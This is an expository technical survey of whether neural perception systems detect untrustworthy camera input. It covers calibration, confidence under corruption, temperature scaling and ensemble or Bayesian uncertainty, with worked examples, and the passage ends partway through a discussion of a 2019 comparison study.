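# Whether neural perception systems know when their inputs have become untrustworthy

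## What would it mean for a perception system to know its input is bad?

A neural perception system is a network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of the world, such as a label for a photograph, a box around a pedestrian, or a sentence about a scene. Engineers train the network on a large set of examples and then run it on data that nobody has checked. Lenses get dirty, light fades, and frames arrive half empty. A standard network still returns an answer because its design gives it no way to withhold one. For about a decade, researchers in machine learning and safety engineering have studied whether the network, or a component attached to it, can signal that its input has gone bad.

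In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a vision-language model (a network that takes in an image and text and outputs text) to choose which of four dishes appeared in a photograph. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the model chose correctly 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but reported an average confidence of 0.87.

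"The model didn't know the picture was too dark" could mean several things, and we would need different experiments to test them.

### Degraded, unfamiliar, wrong

Someone who distrusts a camera system's answer might be asking one of three questions. Is the input degraded, meaning that blur, noise, glare, fog, compression or a dirty lens has destroyed information in it? Is the content unfamiliar, meaning that the scene or object lies outside what the network was trained on, however sharp the picture? Or is this particular answer wrong? Each problem can occur without the others, but bad cases often involve all three at once, which is probably why people confuse them.

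A model can read a degraded image correctly. Under the heaviest motion blur that Ferdous applied, the same model still named 93% of the dishes. A system that treats every degraded image as a mistake will therefore reject images that the model reads correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They put a simple check in front of it that measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Under the mildest of three levels of Gaussian noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the check rejected practically every image.

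Perception systems also make mistakes on sharp images. The runway detector erred on about 20% of the test images before they were corrupted. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) shows six sharp images that three vision-language models all misread. The models denied that objects in plain view were there or got a colour wrong, each time giving the wrong answer a probability above 0.99.

Input can be untrustworthy because its content is unfamiliar, even when the image itself is flawless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and is then shown an airplane. Neither label is correct, but the classifier may still choose one confidently if the airplane has features it uses to tell cats from dogs. A system can also be right about input it wasn't designed for. *Towards Identifying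 and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader tested on German signs and then used on American roads. It is outside its intended scope there, but it will probably still recognize stop signs, which are red octagons in both countries.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for everything that differs from the training data. Li and colleagues split that into covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged (noise, or a cartoon version of a photograph), and semantic shift, which introduces classes absent from the training data. Dario and colleagues count noise and blur as OOD. It is clearer to use "OOD" mainly for unfamiliar content, "degradation" for lost information, and "distribution shift" for any difference between a model's training data and the data it now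 receives.

The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions is an old one in this field. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, already treated error detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as separate problems. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, objected that work on safety monitors had concentrated on OOD detection, when the purpose of a monitor is to discard wrong predictions. They argue that an excellent OOD score can give a false impression of safety. That seems right, but a running system can measure blur, while it has no correct answer to check its prediction against. Engineers therefore keep using degradation and unfamiliarity as proxies for error, and they need to measure how well each one predicts error case by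 case.

### A working definition of "know"

"Know" can have a purely functional meaning here, in three steps:

1. The information that the input is bad is present inside the network.
2. It shows in something the system puts out, such as a lower confidence, a written expression of doubt or an alarm score.
3. The system acts on it: it declines to answer, slows the car, asks for another photograph or hands over to a person.

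None of this depends on consciousness, since a smoke detector passes all three steps for smoke. Research on language models uses a similar approach. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as a gap between how much a scoring method can extract from a model's internal states and how much any method can extract from its output probabilities alone.

The usual tool for step one is a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen network's internal activations to test what information they contain. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for information about image quality in 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other components to use, and found a good deal of it. For some encoders of the CLIP type, which learn by matching images with captions, a linear probe recovered the level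 of JPEG compression, of sharpening and of resizing with over 80% accuracy. Guessing would score 17% on compression and 33% on the other two. Many of these alterations are too slight for a person to see. Encoders that learn from images without labels generally did worst, and the experiments suggest that CLIP-type encoders keep the traces because their training doesn't distort the images heavily. Kläs pointed out that training tends to discard the fact that an image has low resolution, because it doesn't help a network name the object in the image. The results fit that argument rather well, since a network discards information about image quality when its training favors doing so.

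Step one does not automatically lead to step two. Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question asked about, and probed the vision encoders inside six vision-language models. On a set of 83 images, the probes distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, where guessing gets 50%, but the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. The 2% belongs to Qwen3-VL-8B and was nearly guaranteed, because Zhang chose the 83 images for that model's weak response to the blur. The other five models changed their answer on 6% to 11% of the images, which is better evidence. An unchanged answer is not always a fault, since enough detail may survive the blur to justify it.

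It is also easy to read too much into probe results. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes features of the question that any model could extract from internal states specific to one model, such as whether it retrieved a fact. A probe might pick up either. The distinction matters a lot for predicting errors, because a probe that predicts a model's mistakes may only have learned which questions are hard for all models. It hardly matters for blur, because any model could extract blur from the image and the only issue is whether the network represents it.

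Somebody has to write a rule for step three, because a low confidence score does nothing by itself. The score that triggers the rule can come from something other than the network's answer. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency distinguishes three things for a monitor to watch while the system runs: the input, the output, and the network's internal representation of the situation. A car with a good monitor on its camera feed could brake in fog even if the network's own confidence never changed. The car as a whole would then know about the fog in the functional sense, though the network alone might not.

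### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Most work on step two starts from the confidence that a classifier attaches to its answer. The last layer of the network produces one number per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the label with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its output confidence. The formula has two problems. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the labels the network has, so none of the probability can go to "none of these" or "can't see". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two labels, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits and got an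 average confidence of 91%.

In the same experiments, confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the average confidence on wrong answers was 80%, which is far too high. But it was usually lower than the confidence on right answers, so sorting the answers by confidence put most of the errors towards the bottom. The accuracy of confidence levels and their usefulness for ranking answers therefore need to be measured separately.

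Calibration concerns the level. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

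Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The curve plots true alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold. For error detection, the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means guessing.

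Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 90 right, and assigns each answer a confidence of 0.90. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. Every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust, because any threshold keeps all 100 or throws out all 100.

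Another model gets the same 90 answers right, and assigns 0.99 confidence to each of those and 0.80 to each of the ten wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.089, which is worse than the first model's. But its AUROC is 1, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 removes exactly the ten mistakes.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always returning the overall frequency of each label, which gives no information about the particular input. Such a model is calibrated only for data like the clean test set. If bad light cuts its accuracy from 90% to 40% and it keeps reporting 0.90 confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.50. Ferdous found something very similar in practice. The food model's average confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and it looked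 well calibrated on clean photographs because it was nearly always right on them.

AUROC is also used to measure how well an alarm detects degraded inputs, which is easy to confuse with how well it detects errors. Degradation-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen degraded input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, regardless of whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose a robust model gets 90 of 100 clean images right and 90 of 100 blurred ones. An alarm that fires on every blurred image and no clean one has a degradation-detection AUROC of 1, but its error-detection AUROC is 0.5 because the mistakes are spread evenly over both groups. A paper that reports "AUROC 0.97" may mean either measure, so it is worth checking which one it used.

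### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data: the input is ambiguous, and more training examples wouldn't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model: several different settings of its weights fit the training data, they disagree about this input, and more data would narrow them down. To separate the two, a method needs a spread of plausible models, which it gets from an ensemble (several networks, each with its own training run) or from a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Li and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and $\Theta$ stands for the uncertain weights:

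$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\bigl[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, their average prediction has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, because each network's own prediction is just as uncertain. If one network instead gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, the average is the same, but the whole bit is epistemic because it comes only from the disagreement between the networks.

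It isn't obvious whether the uncertainty about a nearly black photograph is aleatoric or epistemic. In principle it is aleatoric, since no amount of training can recover a dish from a frame with no light in it, but a network that was never trained on dark photographs has epistemic uncertainty as well. The formula uses only the networks' outputs, however, so if both networks confidently answer "ramen", both terms are close to zero. Both terms also measure uncertainty about which label applies, which Li and colleagues insist is different from uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. Their example is an ordinary photograph of several objects from ImageNet, a large standard collection. The model is rightly unsure which object to name, even though the photograph is clearly in-distribution.

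### Input quality as a separate term

If confidence answers a question about labels, one remedy is to give input quality a term of its own. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, write the idea as a product:

$$P_{\text{deg}}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \cdot P_{\text{deg}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the detector's output and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data. The prediction term $P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ is the confidence that the network already supplies. The input-validity term $P_{\text{deg}}(x)$ represents whether the image falls within an acceptable visual range, regardless of the network's prediction. If the detector reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.95 in an image with validity 0.1, the product is 0.095. Because the two terms are separate, we can see that the low score comes from the image and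 not from the prediction.

This formula is a design device, not a derived law of probability. Its products over all possible labels sum to $P_{\text{deg}}(x)$, whereas a proper distribution over labels would sum to 1. Nor is 0.095 the chance that the pedestrian is real, as the food model's 93% under heavy blur shows. Becker and colleagues don't treat it as one. In practice they replace the validity term with a distance from typical clean images, without a density estimate, and set a threshold on that distance. They describe the result as a warning signal, not a calibrated forecast of failure. The formula is useful because it keeps high confidence from being taken as evidence that the image is good.

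A system can estimate the actual probability that its output is wrong if suitable labelled data are available. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) uses "uncertainty wrappers", which leave the model unchanged and measure conditions around it, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree groups past cases by these conditions and records how often the model was wrong in each group. The wrapper combines that error rate with an estimate of whether the model is being used outside its intended scope. The labelled data must represent the bad conditions in realistic proportions, whereas Becker and colleagues assume that no examples of failure are available. A carmaker with many labelled rainy frames can build the wrapper. But if the camera then fails in a way that nobody recorded, the tree has no group for it, and the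 best available signal may be a warning that the image looks unlike the clean ones.

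## Does a single network become less confident when its images are corrupted?

A network usually becomes less confident when its images are corrupted, but its accuracy tends to fall further than its confidence. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of test, in which researchers corrupt labeled photographs by a measured amount and compare the network's answers before and after.

### The corruption benchmark

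*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted images that most later work uses. It applies 15 types of corruption, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images, which networks do not train on. The noise group imitates a sensor in low light and errors in stored bits. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera and a camera rushing towards an object. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group consists of changes in contrast, stretched image regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the image set. Corruptions also vary within a severity level, so no two images get the same fog cloud.

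Corrupted images keep their original labels, so any drop in accuracy comes from the corruption and not from new content. But the labels don't distinguish images that a network should be able to classify from images that nobody could. If the heaviest fog hides a dog completely, the best a classifier can do is give some label with very low confidence, and a benchmark that counts errors doesn't reward that.

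Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only errors. They added up a network's errors over the five severities and divided the total by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the standard subject in much of this research, makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but 77% as many, on average, on corrupted ones. They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to represent faults that nobody anticipated. Later studies used the same corruptions and also recorded confidence.

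### Confidence falls by less than accuracy

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort ImageNet photographs into 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, and then corrupted the test images. On clean images the network was right 91% of the time, with an average confidence of 93%. When corruption had lowered accuracy by about 30 points, to about 61%, confidence had dropped by an average of 18.6 points, to about 75%. The gap between them had therefore grown from 2 points to 14. On three other datasets, confidence also fell by roughly six points for every ten points of accuracy lost.

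Su and colleagues picked the 30-point mark because the same network loses that much accuracy on sharp photographs of subtypes it never trained on, such as an unfamiliar kind of fungus. On those photographs, its confidence fell by only 10.8 points. Degradation therefore lowers confidence more than unfamiliar content does for the same loss of accuracy, which is a point in favour of using output confidence to warn of degraded images. But Su and colleagues tested only one architecture in this comparison, and an average over 14 corruption types can hide some that barely change confidence.

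### Why softmax confidence can stay high

Softmax turns the gaps between the class scores (the logits) into probabilities. The amount of evidence in the image affects the result only through those gaps. Take a network with three labels that produces the scores (4, 1, 0):

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{54.6}{54.6+2.7+1} \approx 0.94$$

Halving the scores from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0) lowers the confidence to 0.74, while tripling the original scores to (12, 3, 0) raises it above 0.999. The winning label stays the same in both cases. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the confidence, because the gaps between the scores stay the same.

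Blur lowers confidence if it shrinks the gaps between the top score and the others. It often will, because it removes details that favour the right label, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a blur removes evidence for every label and the scores go from (4, 1, 0) to (3, −1, −1). Confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.96 even though the top score fell, because the second score fell further.

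Ordinary training also pushes the scores apart. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss (the penalty that training tries to minimize) by becoming more confident. Large networks have plenty of capacity to do this. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. Greater depth, greater width and a weaker penalty on large weights all went with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause. These results were on clean images, so a network like the 110-layer one is overconfident even before its images are corrupted.

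### Far from the training data

There is also a theorem about overconfidence, and people sometimes cite it for more than it proves. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of this kind divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within any one region, the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

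$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Now take almost any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line away from the origin. It cannot keep entering new regions forever, because there are finitely many of them, and they are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. From some point on, the line stays inside a single region, where the gap between the scores of labels $k$ and $j$ is

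$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

Here $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for label $k$. The gap between the highest-scoring label's score and every other label's score grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the highest-scoring label's softmax probability approaches 1 as $\alpha$ increases.

The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ in that region be identical, because two labels could otherwise stay tied. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. The proof also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

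The proof explains ordinary blur even less. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so the values stay within the permitted range, and a moderately blurred photograph is still fairly close to the training data. Darkening multiplies the pixels by a factor below 1, whereas the proof scales them up.

The mechanism is somewhat relevant to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by larger and larger factors until their networks labelled it with 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was about 8. They then forced the oversized pixel values back into the permitted range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. So the network labels some valid images with near certainty even though they show no object, but a dirty lens is unlikely to produce such an image.

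Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from training examples, assign nearly the same probability to every class when the input is far from the data. These networks end in the same softmax, so softmax alone does not explain high confidence on such inputs.

Training can partly correct a network's overconfidence. When Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into the training data and penalized confidence on them, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten labels, and its test error stayed at 8.87%. The benefit carried over unevenly to other unfamiliar images. Confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.33 on pictures of house numbers, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100 photographs.

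### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularized a cheap correction for overconfidence, temperature scaling, which is now a standard baseline. It divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. Halving (4, 1, 0) in the example above is temperature scaling with $T = 2$. Engineers choose $T$ after training, using held-out labelled images, so that the probabilities fit the correct labels as well as possible. Temperature scaling doesn't change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. It works well on clean data, where it cut the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

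However, $T$ is the same for every image. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process later. If a clean photograph and a foggy one both produce the scores (4, 1, 0), both get a confidence of 0.74 after rescaling, even if the network is usually right about clean images and usually wrong about foggy ones. Rescaling uses only the scores, so it can't add information about the new image. Ferdous likewise argues that temperature scaling in vision-language models redistributes probability but cannot create a missing signal.

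Rescaling by $T$ can't change how answers rank by confidence when there are only two labels. With more labels, the ranking can shift a little because $T$ changes how much the lower scores count, but this shift has nothing to do with image quality.

Su and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on images of unfamiliar subtypes closed most of the gap in calibration between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes. But to use that temperature, an engineer would have to know which images are unfamiliar, and so would already know which inputs to distrust.

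### Higher confidence at equal accuracy

Confidence can even rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) trained networks to judge whether striped patterns tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. They then changed two properties of the patterns together, one making the task easier and the other making it harder, by amounts that kept accuracy near 70%.

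Shekhar and Rahnev did this in three ways. The first image contained eight striped patches, and the task was to judge their average tilt. They raised both the contrast of the patches and the variation in their tilt. The second had two striped patterns on top of each other, and the task was to give the tilt of the stronger one. Here they raised the contrast of both patterns. The third was a single patch, and they raised both its contrast and its noise.

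One study trained 25 copies each of a small 4-layer network and two much deeper ones, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which had already trained on ImageNet. Average confidence rose with the strength of the image manipulation for every network in every experiment. In most cases it was above 0.9, although about 30% of the answers were wrong. Unfamiliarity with the manipulated images probably doesn't explain this, since the networks had trained on a wide range of these settings.

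Shekhar and Rahnev explain the effect using the networks' final scores. Suppose the score averages +1 for clockwise patterns and −1 for counterclockwise ones, with a standard deviation of 2, and the network answers according to the sign. If the scores follow a bell curve, the network is right 69% of the time. If the averages and the standard deviation all double, the two groups overlap as much as before, so the network is still right 69% of the time. But a score of 2, which gave a confidence of 0.88, becomes 4, which gives 0.98. The measured scores changed in a similar way, with the two groups moving apart and spreading out as contrast and variability rose. Temperature scaling did not remove the effect. This makes sense because dividing the scores from both conditions by the same number still leaves one condition's scores more spread out than the other's.

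Earlier studies had found the same pattern in people, for both the eight patches and the overlapping stripes. Many psychologists attribute it to a bias in which people ignore the evidence against their choice when they judge how sure they are. A standard network has no rule for ignoring that evidence, so Shekhar and Rahnev argue that the bias isn't needed to explain the human results. But the networks differed from people in a fourth task, which was to say whether eight coloured circles were on average closer to red or to blue. With stronger and more varied colours, the networks again became more confident, whereas people in earlier experiments had become less confident.

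With the striped patches, raising the variability alone spread the scores out and moved the two groups closer together, so the task got harder while extreme scores remained common. Noise in a camera image that still has high contrast might do the same and leave confidence high. Fog mainly reduces contrast, so it may well lower confidence more. These are extrapolations, but they would help explain why no single rule covers all corruptions.

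### Newer networks

The pessimism of the late 2010s came largely from results on convolutional networks with ordinary training. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues reported that calibration gets worse as corruption gets heavier, and for a while this seemed true of neural networks in general.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers. Calibration got worse on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but more slowly for two newer designs that don't use convolutions, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other with a mechanism from language models. In most families, the larger networks kept their calibration better under corruption, even though they were slightly worse calibrated on clean images.

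Minderer and colleagues concluded that pretraining didn't explain the differences in calibration between networks. After temperature scaling, one ResNet-type network had an ECE of about 0.018 on clean images whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. They suspect architecture is a major factor. They also warn that the number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration, so small differences between networks probably aren't very meaningful.

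Training also affects a network's confidence. Adversarial training uses images that contain tiny alterations designed to fool the network. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks had lower confidence in their wrong answers, even on clean images. But they were less confident in general, and on clean images their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For common corruptions such as blur or fog, the paper's results section reports that the adversarially trained networks are better at detecting their errors, while its discussion section says the two groups are equal. Some of the adversarially trained networks also had training data that the ordinary ones lacked. The evidence that adversarial training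 helps with these corruptions is therefore weak.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six large pretrained networks on an extended version of ImageNet-C with 19 corruption types. Three recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was right 86% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of roughly 77%. As the corruption got heavier, these three networks became less accurate but better calibrated.

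A network can be well calibrated on corrupted images only because it was underconfident on clean ones. For example, if a network has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence, and corruption lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 12, it ends up almost perfectly calibrated, at 66% and 65%. Its confidence still fell by less than its accuracy, as happened with the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested. Recent networks do seem to have improved somewhat, though. Hekler and colleagues found that they shifted much less towards overconfidence than older networks did, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

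Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on corrupted images for networks that are underconfident on clean ones. A temperature fitted on clean images removes the underconfidence that had limited the network's calibration error under corruption. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with the unscaled network.

It isn't clear what makes the recent networks better. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted those, calibration error again rose along with classification error. They infer that the advantage comes from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than from the architecture. This seems to conflict with Minderer and colleagues' result on pretraining, but Minderer and colleagues changed the amount of pretraining for one type of network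 and tested it on ordinary photographs, whereas Hekler and colleagues used a kind of image that the pretraining had hardly covered. Neither study isolates the cause. Researchers are still working on training methods. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes one with lower ECE than most of its competitors at every severity on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

As of 2026, a large pretrained network that reads ordinary photographs may stay reasonably well calibrated through considerable blur and noise, but it would be unwise to expect the same in a specialized field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained encoders for satellite images under corruptions typical of that field, including cloud. By the third severity grade, the encoders' ranking on clean images was a poor guide to their ranking on corrupted ones, so an engineer could not use clean scores to choose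 a safe encoder. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%. The models were still overconfident, and a rule meant to reject low-confidence answers accepted nearly every answer.

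## Do ensembles and Bayesian networks notice bad input?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks often detect bad input, usually somewhat better than a single network does. A single network returns one set of probabilities, which doesn't show whether an equally good network would have answered differently. Ensembles and Bayesian networks return several predictions for the same image. If those predictions agree on clear images and differ on foggy ones, the disagreement can serve as a warning. This fails when fog makes all the predictions wrong in the same way.

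### Three ways to get several predictions

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any training, and updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to get a posterior. Its prediction for an image $x$ averages over the whole posterior:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size, so engineers average the predictions from a limited number of weight settings. The methods differ in how they obtain those settings.

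A deep ensemble gets them by training perhaps five networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights, so that each ends up with different final weights. Every new image then goes through all five. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and the spread around the average is the uncertainty. This method doesn't specify a prior, but Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats the networks as samples from the distribution of networks that the training procedure could have produced, so their average roughly approximates the integral above.

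Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of the network's internal activations to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the same image produces a slightly different output on each pass. The system runs the image through the network perhaps 25 times and treats the outputs as if they came from separate members of an ensemble.

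Variational inference is closer to the Bayesian recipe. Each weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts both. The curves together form a distribution $q(w)$ that stands in for the posterior, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The left-hand term is small when weights drawn from the curves predict the training labels well. The right-hand term measures how far the curves have moved from the prior, so a weight that the data barely constrain keeps a wide curve. To make a prediction, the system draws a value for every weight, runs the image through the network, and repeats this with new draws.

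### Measuring disagreement

With $M$ members whose probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average to $\bar{p}$, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty becomes something we can calculate by hand:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}(\bar{p})}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{H}(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

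The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much we would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member made the prediction. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the entropy for two labels is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a camera frame contains a pedestrian as 0.95, 0.10 and 0.50. The average estimate is 0.517, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropies of the individual estimates are 0.199, 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.406. Disagreement is the entropy of the average estimate minus this average entropy, or about 0.29 nats.

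On another frame the same networks give 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. The total entropy is 0.1985 and the average member entropy is 0.1978, so disagreement is about 0.0007 nats, roughly 400 times lower than on the first frame. That is the right result if there is a pedestrian. But if fog has blurred a post into a pedestrian's outline, the networks can all make the same mistake, because they learned from the same images and probably rely on the same cues. The ensemble then reports a pedestrian with 95% confidence and almost no disagreement, and no formula that uses only the members' outputs can reveal the error.

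Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, express the problem in terms of error. Let $\bar{L}$ be the average member's loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the combined prediction, and $E$ the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{average member's avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

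The visible part of the error is the amount that averaging the members' predictions removes, and it exists only because the members differ. Any error they all share is in the invisible part. For the foggy post, the average member's loss is 3.009 nats and the ensemble's is 2.996, so the visible part is 0.013 nats. If a perfect predictor would have been certain that there was no pedestrian, that is less than half a percent of the error.

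Disagreement is also zero when all the ensemble members give the same uncertain prediction. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, treats this case as a reason for doubt too. An alarm should therefore use total entropy as well as disagreement.

### The 2019 comparison

Researchers had proposed many of these methods by 2019 but had mostly tested them on clean data. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison on shifted data. They tested an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. They also tested two variants that reduce computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the network's last layer.

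The researchers rotated images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or shifted them sideways by increasing amounts. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities, making 80 corrupted copies of each test set. They also showed the networks images that belonged to none of the known classes, such as house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. Further tests used newsgroup posts, records of ad clicks, and bacterial DNA.

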